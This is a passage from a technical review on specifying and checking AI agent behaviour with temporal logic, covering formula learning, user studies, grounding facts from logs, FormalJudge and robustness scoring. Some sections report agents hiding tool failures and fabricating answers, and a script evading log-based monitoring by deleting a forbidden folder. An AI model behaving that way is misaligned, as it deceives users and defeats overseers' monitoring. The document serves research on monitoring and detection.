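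Roy and Huang prove that the procedure ends with a formula equivalent to the user's if that formula is within the size limit, the program can always find a distinguishing run when one exists, and every answer is correct. Each answer eliminates at least one possible meaning, so after the initial runs the program asks at most one fewer question than there are different meanings on the list. That limit could be very large with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas, but most answers eliminate many formulas. Across 20 target formulas, the program needed 16.2 answers on average, including ten about randomly chosen initial runs, and never more than 32. For 16 targets in simulated environments, such as one where a taxi collects a passenger, it needed 12.5 on average.

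A team might prefer to stop early and check the current guess on random runs. If the guess agrees with the user on *P* random runs, then with confidence 1 − δ it disagrees with the user on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/*P* of all runs drawn in the same way. For 60 runs and 95% confidence, this limit is 5%. But when Roy and Huang let the program stop early in the simulated environments, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. The wrong formulas that also passed a longer check of 300 runs differed from the target on at most 0.2% of runs. Similarly, if a formula were wrong about one session in 500, a manager who read 60 random transcripts before approving it would see no example of the error almost nine times in ten.

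Roy and Huang simulated the user with a program that held the target formula and evaluated it on each run, so their experiments show how many answers the method needs but not whether people can give them. A wrong answer would permanently delete the correct formula from the list. The results with wrong hints give some idea of this risk. When the method used wrong hints only to decide which rival to try first, they did not change the final result. When it used them to exclude formulas, it found the right one in 58 or 74 of 100 runs, depending on the kind of hint, instead of in all 100. Roy and Huang leave human users and unreliable answers to future work.

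### Fewer and shorter questions

The number of questions matters more when people make mistakes. Suppose a manager judges each run correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance of getting all 16 answers right is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, compared with 81% for four answers.

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, built a tool called ARTEMIS that asks fewer questions by comparing many formulas at once. It looks for a run *t* that makes

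min(number of formulas that accept *t*, number that reject *t*)

as large as possible. At best, each answer then eliminates half the candidates, so 16 candidates take four questions. Comparing them two at a time could take 15.

The shop's rule "after a fraud alert, pay no refund until a manager clears the case" shows how this works. Suppose a language model has produced four candidates with different meanings:

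- A: G(*alert* → (¬*refund* W *cleared*)), the intended rule;
- B: G(*alert* → (¬*refund* U *cleared*)), which also requires a manager to clear every alert;
- C: G(*alert* → ¬*refund*) W *cleared*, which has the wrong scope;
- D: G(*alert* → G ¬*refund*), which bans refunds permanently after an alert.

| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alert, cleared, refund, alert | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
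| cleared, alert, refund | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| alert, cleared, refund | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The first run splits the candidates evenly. If the manager accepts it, A and C remain, and the second run tells them apart; if the manager rejects it, B and D remain, and the third run tells them apart. Two answers are enough, while comparing the formulas in pairs could take three. But the first run has four steps and two alerts, and it is harder to judge than the one-step run "alert", which is enough to tell A from B.

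ARTEMIS keeps its runs short by dividing the requirement first. A language model splits the sentence into parts and proposes readings of each part in FRET's structured English. The user confirms that the parts leave nothing out, then judges runs for one part at a time. In an example from aircraft control, the phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup" had nine candidate readings. Three answers were enough to select "at the next step", and the runs showed only whether the pull-up was active.

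On five collections of real requirements, the tool's translations were 1.57 times as accurate as those of earlier methods. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it reduced the work of checking 2.5-fold on average and 10.8-fold at most, though less work doesn't by itself mean better answers. Mendoza and colleagues assume that people often find it easier to judge one run than a whole formula, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

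Halving also works less well when no run satisfies more than one candidate, because a rejection then eliminates at most one. The questions can only separate the candidates that the tool has, so no run will expose an error that all of them share. Roy and Huang's list contains every formula up to a certain size, which protects against a missing candidate but not against a missing proposition, such as one that records whose case the manager cleared.

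Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) describe an earlier tool from two of the same researchers in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*. This tool does have the user check formulas, but only in small pieces. The model splits a long description into phrases and translates each one, and a program assembles the translations. In a case study of a hardware protocol, checking one component's specification meant reviewing 96 small translations and correcting 18 formulas and 11 ways of splitting the text. This suits an engineer who can read temporal logic, but most managers of refund desks can't read it.

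### What developers did with TiCoder

TiCoder applies the same idea to programs. It has a language model write several programs and several tests, picks a test that divides the programs as evenly as possible, and asks the user whether that test should pass. Lahiri gives the example of a request for the elements that two lists share. The tool asks whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user says no, and the tool discards every program that keeps repeats. A first paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), simulated the user and left a user study for later. TiCoder's developers have since tested it with people.

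Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, recruited 15 programmers for the later study. Each did three short tasks, with a different assistant for each. In every task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five candidates. The other four contained real errors made by a language model. The first assistant only showed all five programs. The second asked whether each of two tests should pass and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third showed only the input of each test and asked the participant for the right output.

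| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all programs | 40% | 45 |
| Asks whether a test should pass | 84% | 28 |
| Asks for the right output | 64% | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Differences in time were not significant either.

One task shows why supplying an output is riskier than judging one. The program had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct output is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. That mistake ruled out every correct program, so those participants could no longer find one.

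Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it. This is a serious worry because people in the capture-the-flag study leaned towards approval. But in another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and every participant noticed, which is some evidence against the worry.

The set-up favoured the tool. The researchers had chosen tests that caught one or two of the faulty programs, so a participant who answered correctly had fewer programs left to read. They also gave everyone a clear description of the task, to imitate a user who knows what the program should do. Nine of the 15 participants were at universities, although Lahiri later described the group as professional developers. Even so, each person used all three assistants, which makes the comparison stronger than one would expect from 15 people.

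### Summarising everything a policy allows

Checking single runs can miss a permission that nobody thought to ask about. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that describes everything a specification allows. It works on cloud access policies, which state who may read or change which files.

The tool turns the policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the permitted requests, then extracts a text pattern that matches the permitted files. This exact pattern can be unreadable. It ran to over 4,000 characters for a musician who wants to publish one folder of songs and one of lyrics. A language model therefore shortens the pattern, in this case to one that names just the two folders. To check the shortened pattern against the exact one, a program counts the strings, up to a length limit,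 that match both and divides by the number that match at least one. If the result falls below a threshold set by the user, the tool returns the exact pattern instead. The check is necessary because language models don't interpret policies reliably. In the same study, reasoning models correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a given request only 59% to 68% of the time, though newer models have since replaced them.

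Vatsa and colleagues recruited 41 graduate students and software engineers to review policies, first in the original code and then with the tool. In one scenario, a broad permission was hidden among restrictive ones. In the other, participants were asked what had changed between two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests.

| Question | Correct from code | Correct with the tool |
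|---|---|---|
| Which files does the policy allow? | 61.0% | 100% |
| Give an allowed file outside the intended folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Which files became accessible? | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Which files lost access? | 39.0% | 92.7% |

All the differences except the one in the second row were statistically significant. Everyone saw the code first, because using the tool first would have revealed the answers, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same policy twice. The researchers estimated this effect by assuming that practice explained all the improvement in the second row, where half of those who were wrong at first (6 of 12, net) corrected themselves. At that rate, practice alone would have raised the last row to about 70%, well below the observed 92.7%. The estimate is based on very few people, but practice would have to be far more effective than estimated to explain the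 whole gain.

Participants had to answer what the policy allows, and they could read the answer in the tool's summary. The study shows that people can use an accurate summary to answer such questions, which most did not manage with the original code. It doesn't test whether they would notice that the policy allows something they didn't want.

### When the user has no answer yet

No study here gave people the same requirement as a formula and as a set of runs and compared the results. The nearest comparison is Siu and colleagues' reanalysis of Greenman and colleagues' data, in which people matched single traces to formulas more accurately than the capture-the-flag players judged whole specifications. But the trace questions had two possible answers instead of three, and everyone answering them had some training in the logic. The participants also compared each trace with a formula, whereas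 a manager would compare the trace with what the shop wants.

TiCoder and PolicySummarizer provide direct evidence, from three small programming tasks and two reviews of access policies, that people judge better with this kind of help. Roy and Huang's method and ARTEMIS handle the temporal rules that a refund agent needs, but their reported figures cover the number of questions, the effort and the accuracy of translation, not how well people judge. A shop that used either method would be assuming that the benefits seen with programs and file permissions carry over to an agent's sessions.

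All the studies with people also had known right answers, set by the rules of the game, a reference program or the policy's own logic. A manager may have no answer in mind. For example, they may never have thought about whether the agent should confirm a customer's identity before it declines to refund a gift card. A tool that accepts only yes or no will then turn a guess into a rule. TiCoder lets users say that a test is undefined and then removes no programs, and Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to have an option to skip. Roy and Huang's simulated user can answer "unsure" to questions asked in ordinary language, but has to accept or reject every run.

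A shop could ask two managers to label the same runs separately. If they disagree about the gift card, the policy is unsettled on that point, and they need to decide it before anyone chooses a formula. The labelled runs are also worth keeping, with a short reason for each label. They can serve as tests when somebody changes the formula, and a later manager who disagrees with a label can see why the shop chose it.

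## Establishing the facts about an output

To apply ¬*refund* W *verified* to a session, a checker must determine at each step whether an identity check succeeded and whether the agent issued a refund. Deciding which propositions are true of an output is called *grounding*, and a grounding error can produce a wrong verdict even if the formula is correct.

### Logs, records and narrow questions

The simplest source of facts about an output is the log of tool calls. In an example from *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a file called README.md and the tool returns "hello". The paper's program divides the run into four time points: the start, the call, the return and the end. "The agent calls the read tool" is true only at the second point, and "the result contains 'hello'" is true only at the third. The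 program that evaluates the formulas receives only these truth values, not the log.

The shop needs separate propositions for the agent's call to the payment tool and the tool's report of success. If a single proposition, *refund*, becomes true when the agent calls the tool, a monitor can still stop the payment, but an audit will also count refunds that the bank rejected. If it becomes true only when the tool reports success, the audit will be right, but the monitor will be too late to stop the payment.

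A log shows what the agent asked for and what the tools reported, which may not be everything that happened. In another example from Fu and colleagues, an agent runs a script with a harmless name. The script creates a forbidden folder, and a later step deletes it. The log records only that the script ran, and the machine's final state shows no sign of the folder. Fu and colleagues therefore let propositions refer to the machine's state, such as whether a folder exists, and check them with read-only commands throughout the run. Saving the whole state at every step would take too many resources, so they check only the parts that the propositions mention.

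Structured records, such as an order database, supply facts that the agent's log may lack, including an order's original payment method. They work well when the record contains the answer. In their survey of fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which compares financial claims written by language models with companies' filed figures. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. A full assessment would also have to count the correct claims it rejected.

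Some propositions depend on what a message means. "Gift cards aren't refundable, I'm afraid" makes *declined* true, but "let me see whether we can refund this" doesn't, and no database field records the difference. A language model can answer a narrow yes-or-no question about it. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check, for example, whether an agent disclosed a problem to the user. The prompt limits the model to the agent's final message, because an error that only the agent saw has not been disclosed.

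| Proposition | Source | A likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid | Tool-call log | The bank rejected the payment later |
| The money went to the original card | Order database | The customer has since replaced the card |
| The agent declined the request | Model reads the message | The model takes "not yet" for a refusal |

A model could instead read the whole session and give the verdict directly, but it would have to work out both what happened and whether the order of events was allowed. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) had a model label the events and a program evaluate the temporal formula. This way, even small labelling models matched or beat frontier models that judged the whole record. Models that judged directly became less accurate as related events were further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew.

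Direct judges are also unstable. When Fu and colleagues condensed the logs of 800 runs, a model judge changed its verdict on task completion in 21.5% of them and on security in 11.9%. Removing the agent's reasoning from the logs changed 16.6% of the task completion verdicts and 12.0% of the security verdicts. The formula-based verdicts never changed, since they don't depend on the agent's commentary, but a wrong formula or a badly defined proposition would cause the same error every time.

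Splitting a judgement into small questions doesn't always help. Kekatos and colleagues describe the evidence from fact-checking as mixed, because breaking a claim into parts can improve accuracy but also introduces noise.

### Conversations as traces

A chatbot that calls no tools still produces a trace. Alamdari and colleagues treat any language model as a system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step. A *labelling function* takes the history so far and returns the set of propositions that are true at that point. If a model writes a long answer to one question, each sentence can count as a separate output, with empty inputs after the first. One of their example customer service rules is to greet the customer warmly and give an agent identification number before any further conversation. A program can find the number, but somebody has to define "warmly" before a model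 can label greetings consistently.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats each exchange, a user's message and the reply, as one step. Its propositions describe the user's message, the reply, or the history, such as whether an aim the user stated earlier is still active. Propositions about the user's message may depend only on what came before the reply. Otherwise, a labeller that had seen the agent approve a refund might assume the customer had asked for one.

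Li and colleagues also explain how specific a proposition should be. If it contains the verdict, such as "the agent handled the refund correctly", the formula only repeats the labeller's opinion. If it records only a surface cue, such as the word "refund", its truth value will change with the wording, and it won't distinguish a promise of a refund from a refusal. "The agent told the customer that the refund is approved" is between these extremes, and a person can check it against a particular message. SpecGuard has 15 propositions of this kind and stores the evidence for each one it marks as true, so a reviewer who doubts an alarm can see which exchange caused it.

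### How errors in the facts add up

Suppose a verdict depends on five facts and the checker gets each right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. With twenty facts, it is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. To get all twenty right in 95% of sessions, the checker would need about 99.7% accuracy on each.

Real errors tend to occur together because the same model usually answers all the questions about a session, so one misread message can affect several answers. For example, Zhou and colleagues ask separately whether a tool failed and whether the agent read the file successfully, and a confusing error message could make both answers wrong. If each answer is right 97% of the time, all five facts would be right in 97% of sessions if the errors always coincided, but in only 85% if no two ever did. For twenty facts, the range widens to between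 40% and 97%.

Many wrong facts also leave the verdict unchanged. One of Zhou and colleagues' formulas classifies an agent as deceptive if

*tool_error* ∧ *substantive_answer* ∧ ¬*disclosed*,

which means that a tool failed and the agent gave a full answer anyway without mentioning the failure. In one of their cases, an agent had to summarise a briefing on media ethics. The tool couldn't open the file, and the agent wrote a detailed policy memo as if it had read it. A plain model judge called this honest, but the three facts make the formula true. With independent errors of 3% per fact, at least one of the three facts is wrong 8.7% of the time, whatever happened, but the effect on this formula varies:

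| What happened | Right verdict | Chance that errors change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failed, agent answered and hid the failure | Deceptive | 8.7% |
| Tool worked, agent answered | Honest | 2.8% |
| Tool failed, agent said so and gave no answer | Honest | 0.1% |

Deception requires all three parts to be true, so an error about any one of them is enough to miss a real deception. A false accusation requires an error about the specific part that is false, or two errors at once if two parts are false.

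Temporal formulas can be more fragile. Under ¬*refund* W *verified*, the ban on refunds ends if the labeller wrongly marks *verified* as true at any step before the payment, so the risk grows with the length of the session. If the labeller makes that mistake at 1% of steps, a refund that follows 20 steps without a real identity check will pass 18% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to ask several models and take a vote. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles the questions a labeller answers. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two models, then *n* models are worth about

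*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli measured *r* = 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

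*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, found almost the same value, with its 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 votes. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a shop that adds a second labeller should choose one from a different family. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel gained almost nothing over its best member on one set of questions and did worse on two others. Voting can therefore help, but much less than the number of voters suggests. The same caution applies to translating a chatbot's answer several times and comparing the results. Some video checkers attach a calibrated confidence to each proposition instead of forcing a yes or no.

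### FormalJudge

Zhou and colleagues' system, FormalJudge, published in February 2026, combines these ways of finding facts with a solver. It has four phases:

1. A language model splits the request into small facts to establish and constraints on them.
2. A program extracts the facts it can parse from structured data. A model answers the remaining questions, each from only the relevant part of the record.
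3. A model writes a specification in Dafny that combines the facts.
4. The SMT solver Z3 decides whether the specification holds.

Their worked example is a request to book a trip to Paris with a budget of $800, on the condition that "if flying, hotel must start on arrival day". The agent books a flight for $450 that leaves New York on 15 March and arrives on 16 March. It then books a hotel for $300, starting on 15 March. FormalJudge extracts five facts: there is a flight, the total is $750, the budget is $800, arrival is on 16 March and check-in is on 15 March. The budget constraint, 750 ≤ 800, holds. The date constraint is

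*has_flight* → *check-in* ≥ *arrival*,

and it fails because 15 March is before 16 March. FormalJudge rejects the booking, which is the right verdict.

However, the customer asked for the hotel to start *on* the arrival day, and the formula requires only that it start on that day or later. If the agent had booked the hotel from 17 March, the booking would have satisfied the formula but left the traveller without a room on the first night. All five facts and the solver's reasoning would still have been correct. The correct constraint is *check-in* = *arrival*. Moving the check-in date one day in each direction, as in Lahiri's test with altered outputs, would have exposed the error.

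Once the facts in the example are fixed, the solver only has to compare two amounts and two dates. Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny gives stronger guarantees than a Python script because it can prove properties for all inputs. That advantage matters when many runs share a specification, but for this one booking, a script with the same two comparisons would give the same result.

They tested FormalJudge on three benchmarks, using recorded runs by seven agent models. Agent-SafetyBench covers risky tool use, VitaBench covers errands such as food delivery and travel bookings, and Deceivers tests whether agents admit that a tool has failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge in the main comparison. These are the average accuracies across the seven agents:

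| Benchmark | Plain model judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over model judges. Their published scores give gains of 17.7 percentage points over the plain judge and 11.3 over the judge that writes Python. The second comparison is the better test of what the formal language adds, because both methods use a program to carry out the logic.

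The reference labels make these gains harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each evaluate every run three times, and treated the majority vote as the truth. Accuracy here means agreement with that vote, so an error that all three models share counts as a correct answer. At the correlation Kohli measured, three models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. One of the three was also the judge under test, but this was equally true for the plain judge that FormalJudge beat.

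The appendices describe different labels for some experiments. For VitaBench, Claude Opus 4.5 alone set the labels. For Deceivers, they came from the experiment's design. The researchers broke the tools in half of the runs and expected a run to be deceptive if the agent then gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. These labels don't depend on a model's judgment, but they follow almost exactly the same rule as the formula for hidden tool failures. FormalJudge was given this rule in logical form, while the plain judge was asked only whether the agent was honest or deceptive. Some of FormalJudge's 28-point gain on Deceivers therefore probably comes from having the definition of deception behind the labels.

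Consistent with what Alamdari and colleagues found, a model with 7 billion parameters using FormalJudge detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy. The accuracy of ordinary model judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest. A fluent, made-up memo can persuade a judge that reads it as a whole, but it doesn't change whether the tool returned an error.

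Zhou and colleagues also gave agents that failed a check on Agent-SafetyBench the Dafny specification, the constraints they had violated and an explanation, then had them try again. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, whereas it reached only about 85% with the best feedback method based on prompting alone. The scores of two smaller models also rose, from 34.3% to 74.2% for Qwen-14B and from 30.8% to 49.4% for Qwen-7B. The precise feedback clearly helped the agents pass. However, Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the specifications, another model gave the final verdict, and the agents could read the rules they had to satisfy. A person might therefore still call some of the passing runs unsafe, for instance if a specification had a gap like the one in the hotel rule.

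According to Zhou and colleagues, most of FormalJudge's remaining errors come from the language models when they split the request or extract facts. Some of these errors will be systematic. In the Deceivers experiments, for example, the extraction step reads at most 1,500 characters of a file. If the requested figure appears further down, the model may report that the file lacks it, and asking again won't help.

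### What the records leave out

A checker can ground a proposition only if the record contains the relevant fact. Kekatos and colleagues measured how often that is the case by applying metric first-order temporal logic to recorded agent runs. They wrote five general obligations, each requiring approval before a type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data outside, and changing a device or its settings. The first, for example, is

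G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)),

where O without a time limit means "at some earlier step".

The obligations flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, each built from calls that look harmless one at a time. In AgentDojo, they flagged a similar share of attacks (70.1%), but also 29.3% of benign runs. That false positive rate is far too high for a monitor that blocks actions, though the flags could help people decide which runs to review. In banking, where harmless tasks also move money, the obligations flagged 79.2% of benign runs.

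The false alarms occurred mainly because the records lacked approvals and timestamps. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. Ordinary conversations often lack timestamps too, because most common chatbots don't add them to messages (*Before You Continue*, 2026).

Approvals are not rare in agent sessions generally, but how often they occur depends on the form of the interaction. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs from τ-bench and found that in 52.5% of them the user gave permission before the agent changed a record. AgentDojo's users speak only once, so even a better log would contain no approvals. STAC's users speak again, but only three of its chains contained an approval before the harmful step.

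Errors in grounding also affected the results. The researchers classified tools by keywords in their names, exactly matching a person's classification for 47 of 54 tools. With other reasonable classifications, detection in AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%. An early version searched for "ack" to find acknowledgements, but also matched "invite_user_to_slack". Each call to that tool then counted as an approval and suppressed every later obligation in the run. Correcting this and a similar slip raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Voting among monitors would not have caught such an error, because they all read the same list of events. On STAC, four monitors, one of them with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 chains.

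Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields. For a $140 refund, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 3 December, 14:05 |
| actor | refund agent |
| tool | issue_refund |
| action | pay |
| object | order 17 |
| recipient | the card used for order 17 |
| source | order database |
| approval_id | approval 302 |
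| session_id | session 8841 |
| state_before | $0 refunded on order 17 |
| state_after | $140 refunded on order 17 |
| trust_domain | the shop's own systems |

The existing collections supply the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. The other fields would let the shop check its rule that a refund of more than $100 needs a manager's approval for that order within the previous 24 hours. The approval number leads to the manager's own entry, where the object field identifies the order and the timestamp shows when the manager approved the refund. Comparing the two states shows whether the refunded total rose by the right amount. The schema has no separate field for the amount, so the shop would have to add one or calculate the amount from the two states. The entry should also include the source and the trust domain, because records open to outside influence can mislead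 the monitor.

Most of these fields are easy to record because the software already has the information when the agent calls the tool. The approval field, however, stays empty unless the shop designs the conversation so that someone can approve the payment before the agent makes it, and decides which replies count as approval. A manager who writes "looks fine, but check the receipt first" has approved the refund only on a condition, which a single approval number would not show.

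## Turning the check into a score

Once a checker has the facts about a session, it can evaluate each formula and list the verdicts. A manager comparing two agents or picking the best of five draft itineraries usually wants a single number instead. Several methods can produce one, and they can rank the same outputs differently.

### Counting, weighting and ranking

Suppose the refund desk has ten requirements. One is to verify identity before paying, and the other nine are lesser ones, such as greeting the customer and replying within five minutes. Here is how four common scores treat three sessions:

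| Score | Session 1: misses only the identity check | Session 2: misses two lesser requirements | Session 3: meets all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Share of requirements met | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, identity counts five times | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Priority order, identity first | worst | middle | best |

Session 1 has a share of 0.9 and ranks above session 2, although the agent in session 1 may have paid a thief. The share also depends on how the analyst split the purpose into formulas. If the identity rule becomes three formulas (the lookup succeeded, the order exists, the customer owns it) and the agent breaks all three, the same session scores 9/12, or 0.75.

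Pass-or-fail scoring avoids this, but it counts a slow reply and a payment to a stranger as equal failures. It works best when there are only a few requirements and all of them matter. Dantas and colleagues use it to calculate an agent's *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without violating the specification. Separate rates for correctness and compliance would be less informative, because an agent that is correct on 80% of tasks and compliant on 80% could be both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them.

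Benchmarks for instruction following involve the same choice. Their prompts contain constraints that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. IFEval, which researchers at Google published in 2023, reports both the share of constraints a model meets and the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. If each prompt has three constraints and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently, it meets all three on 73% of prompts. Neither figure measures whether the answer is good, since a program that counts words doesn't check whether they answer the question.

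A weighted sum lets the shop give identity more weight, but enough small successes can still make up for a large failure. To prevent that here, the identity check must weigh more than the other nine requirements combined. If it has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1 each, a session that fails only the identity check scores 9/19, and a session that passes only the identity check scores 10/19. The weighted sum then treats identity exactly as a priority ordering would.

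A priority ordering compares sessions on the most important requirement first and uses the next only to break ties. This suits yes-or-no requirements but can be too strict for numerical ones, because a one-cent difference in the first quantity outweighs any difference in the second. A simple compromise is to reject every output that breaks a hard requirement and use a score to compare the rest.

### Measuring how often a system meets a goal

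*Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) raised a more basic objection to weighted averages. Nobody can say what it means for a goal such as "fast intervention" to be satisfied to degree 0.7. The people involved supply the weights, and even after the system is running, there is no clear way to test whether weights of 3 and 5 were right.

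Their alternative gives each goal a quantity that someone can measure. The main example is the London Ambulance Service, whose goal was to get an ambulance to every urgent incident within 14 minutes. The quantity is the response time, and the degree of satisfaction consists of two probabilities:

| Measure | At the time | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival within 8 minutes | 35% | 50% |
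| Probability of arrival within 14 minutes | 80% | 95% |

The refund desk could similarly measure how many eligible refunds it pays within an hour and within a day. The choice of measure matters, as Letier and van Lamsweerde point out. If nine refunds take an hour each and the tenth takes 91 hours, the average is 10 hours, the same as if all ten had taken 10 hours. But the share paid within a day is 90% in the first case and 100% in the second.

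The method also computes a goal's measure from the measures of its subgoals. For instance, response time is the sum of the time to mobilise an ambulance, the expected travel time and any delay on the road. To get the probability of arriving within 14 minutes, an analyst estimates how each part varies and combines the estimates, assuming the parts vary independently.

The assumption of independence can be badly wrong. In a design for a mine, Letier and van Lamsweerde found that the same sensor switched on the pump when the water rose and triggered the alarm if the pump failed. Suppose each safeguard fails in one flood out of 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail in one flood out of 10,000, but if a broken sensor causes every failure, both fail in one out of 100. The refund desk would have the same weakness if its identity check and its fraud alert both relied on the customer's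 email account.

Rates like these describe a system over many cases, so we can't use them to score a single refund, which the agent either pays within the hour or doesn't.

### Robustness

One way to score a single output is to measure how close it came to a different verdict. Signal temporal logic, which suited the rule about the refund queue, makes this possible because its basic statements have the form f ≥ 0, where f is a number computed from quantities that vary over time. For example, "Spending stays within $800" becomes 800 − *spent* ≥ 0. "Always", "eventually" and "until" work as before, except that each can be limited to a time interval.

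In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) define *robustness* as the size of the disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. They compare two signals under the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, but one barely reaches the thresholds, and a little random noise is enough to make it fail.

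Finding the exact distance to the nearest violation is hard in general, so in practice a program computes a cautious estimate from the structure of the formula. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give these rules for the value of a formula at time *t*:

- a basic statement f ≥ 0 has the value of f at *t*;
- "not φ" has minus the value of φ;
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two values, and "φ or ψ" the larger;
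- "always φ" has the smallest value that φ takes in the interval, and "eventually φ" the largest;
- for "φ until ψ", take each time in the interval, find the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then, and keep the largest result.

The signal satisfies the formula if the robustness *r* is positive and violates it if *r* is negative. This verdict stays the same as long as every *f* changes by less than |*r*| at every moment.

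The trip to Paris that FormalJudge checked has a budget of $800. Spending is $450 after the flight and $750 after the hotel, so the margins are $350 and $50. Because the constraint uses "always", its robustness is the smaller margin, $50. An unexpected baggage fee of more than $50 would put the trip over budget.

An output with a larger margin isn't always better. A $100 trip on a night bus would have a margin of 700, but a customer with $800 to spend may not want the cheapest trip. Robustness measures how far an output is from violating the constraint, so it matches quality only where more distance is better.

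A rule with a condition can also score well vacuously, when the condition never arises, because the score of "if φ then ψ" is the larger of the scores of "not φ" and ψ. The shop's rule requires a queue above 50 to fall below 20 within half an hour. On a quiet day with a constant queue of 5, the queue stays 45 requests below the threshold, so the rule scores 45. On a day when the queue jumps to 60 and the desk brings it down to 18 in time, the rule scores at most 2. The quiet day scores higher, even though only the busy day shows that the desk can handle a surge.

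A margin measured only in signal value can also miss problems with timing. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must each become positive at some point in an interval. One is positive for most of the interval, one spikes briefly, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same maximum, so they get the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the third fail. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second measure, *time robustness*, which is how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

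### The choice of units

Suppose the customer also wanted the Paris trip booked within 24 hours, and the agent took 22. The budget has a margin of 50 dollars and the deadline has a margin of 2 hours. The score for "and" is the smaller margin, 2, so the deadline appears tighter. If the log records time in minutes, the deadline's margin is 120 and the budget appears tighter. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 50/800 = 0.0625 for the budget and 2/24 ≈ 0.083 for the deadline, which again makes the budget tighter.

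The choice can reverse a ranking. Compare the booking with an alternative that costs more but takes less time:

| Booking | Money left | Time left | Smaller raw margin | Smaller margin after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 | 2 hours | 2 | 0.0625 |
| Alternative | $30 | 10 hours | 10 | 0.0375 |

The alternative has the higher raw score, but the first booking has the higher scaled score. The verdicts don't change, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. A team can therefore ignore units if it only blocks violations, but not if it picks the highest-scoring output.

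In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a robustness value has no direct physical meaning when a formula mixes units, which they attribute to the standard definition. The problem also affects automated testing, where a program searches for inputs that make robustness negative. According to *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019), the efficiency of that search can depend on the units used.

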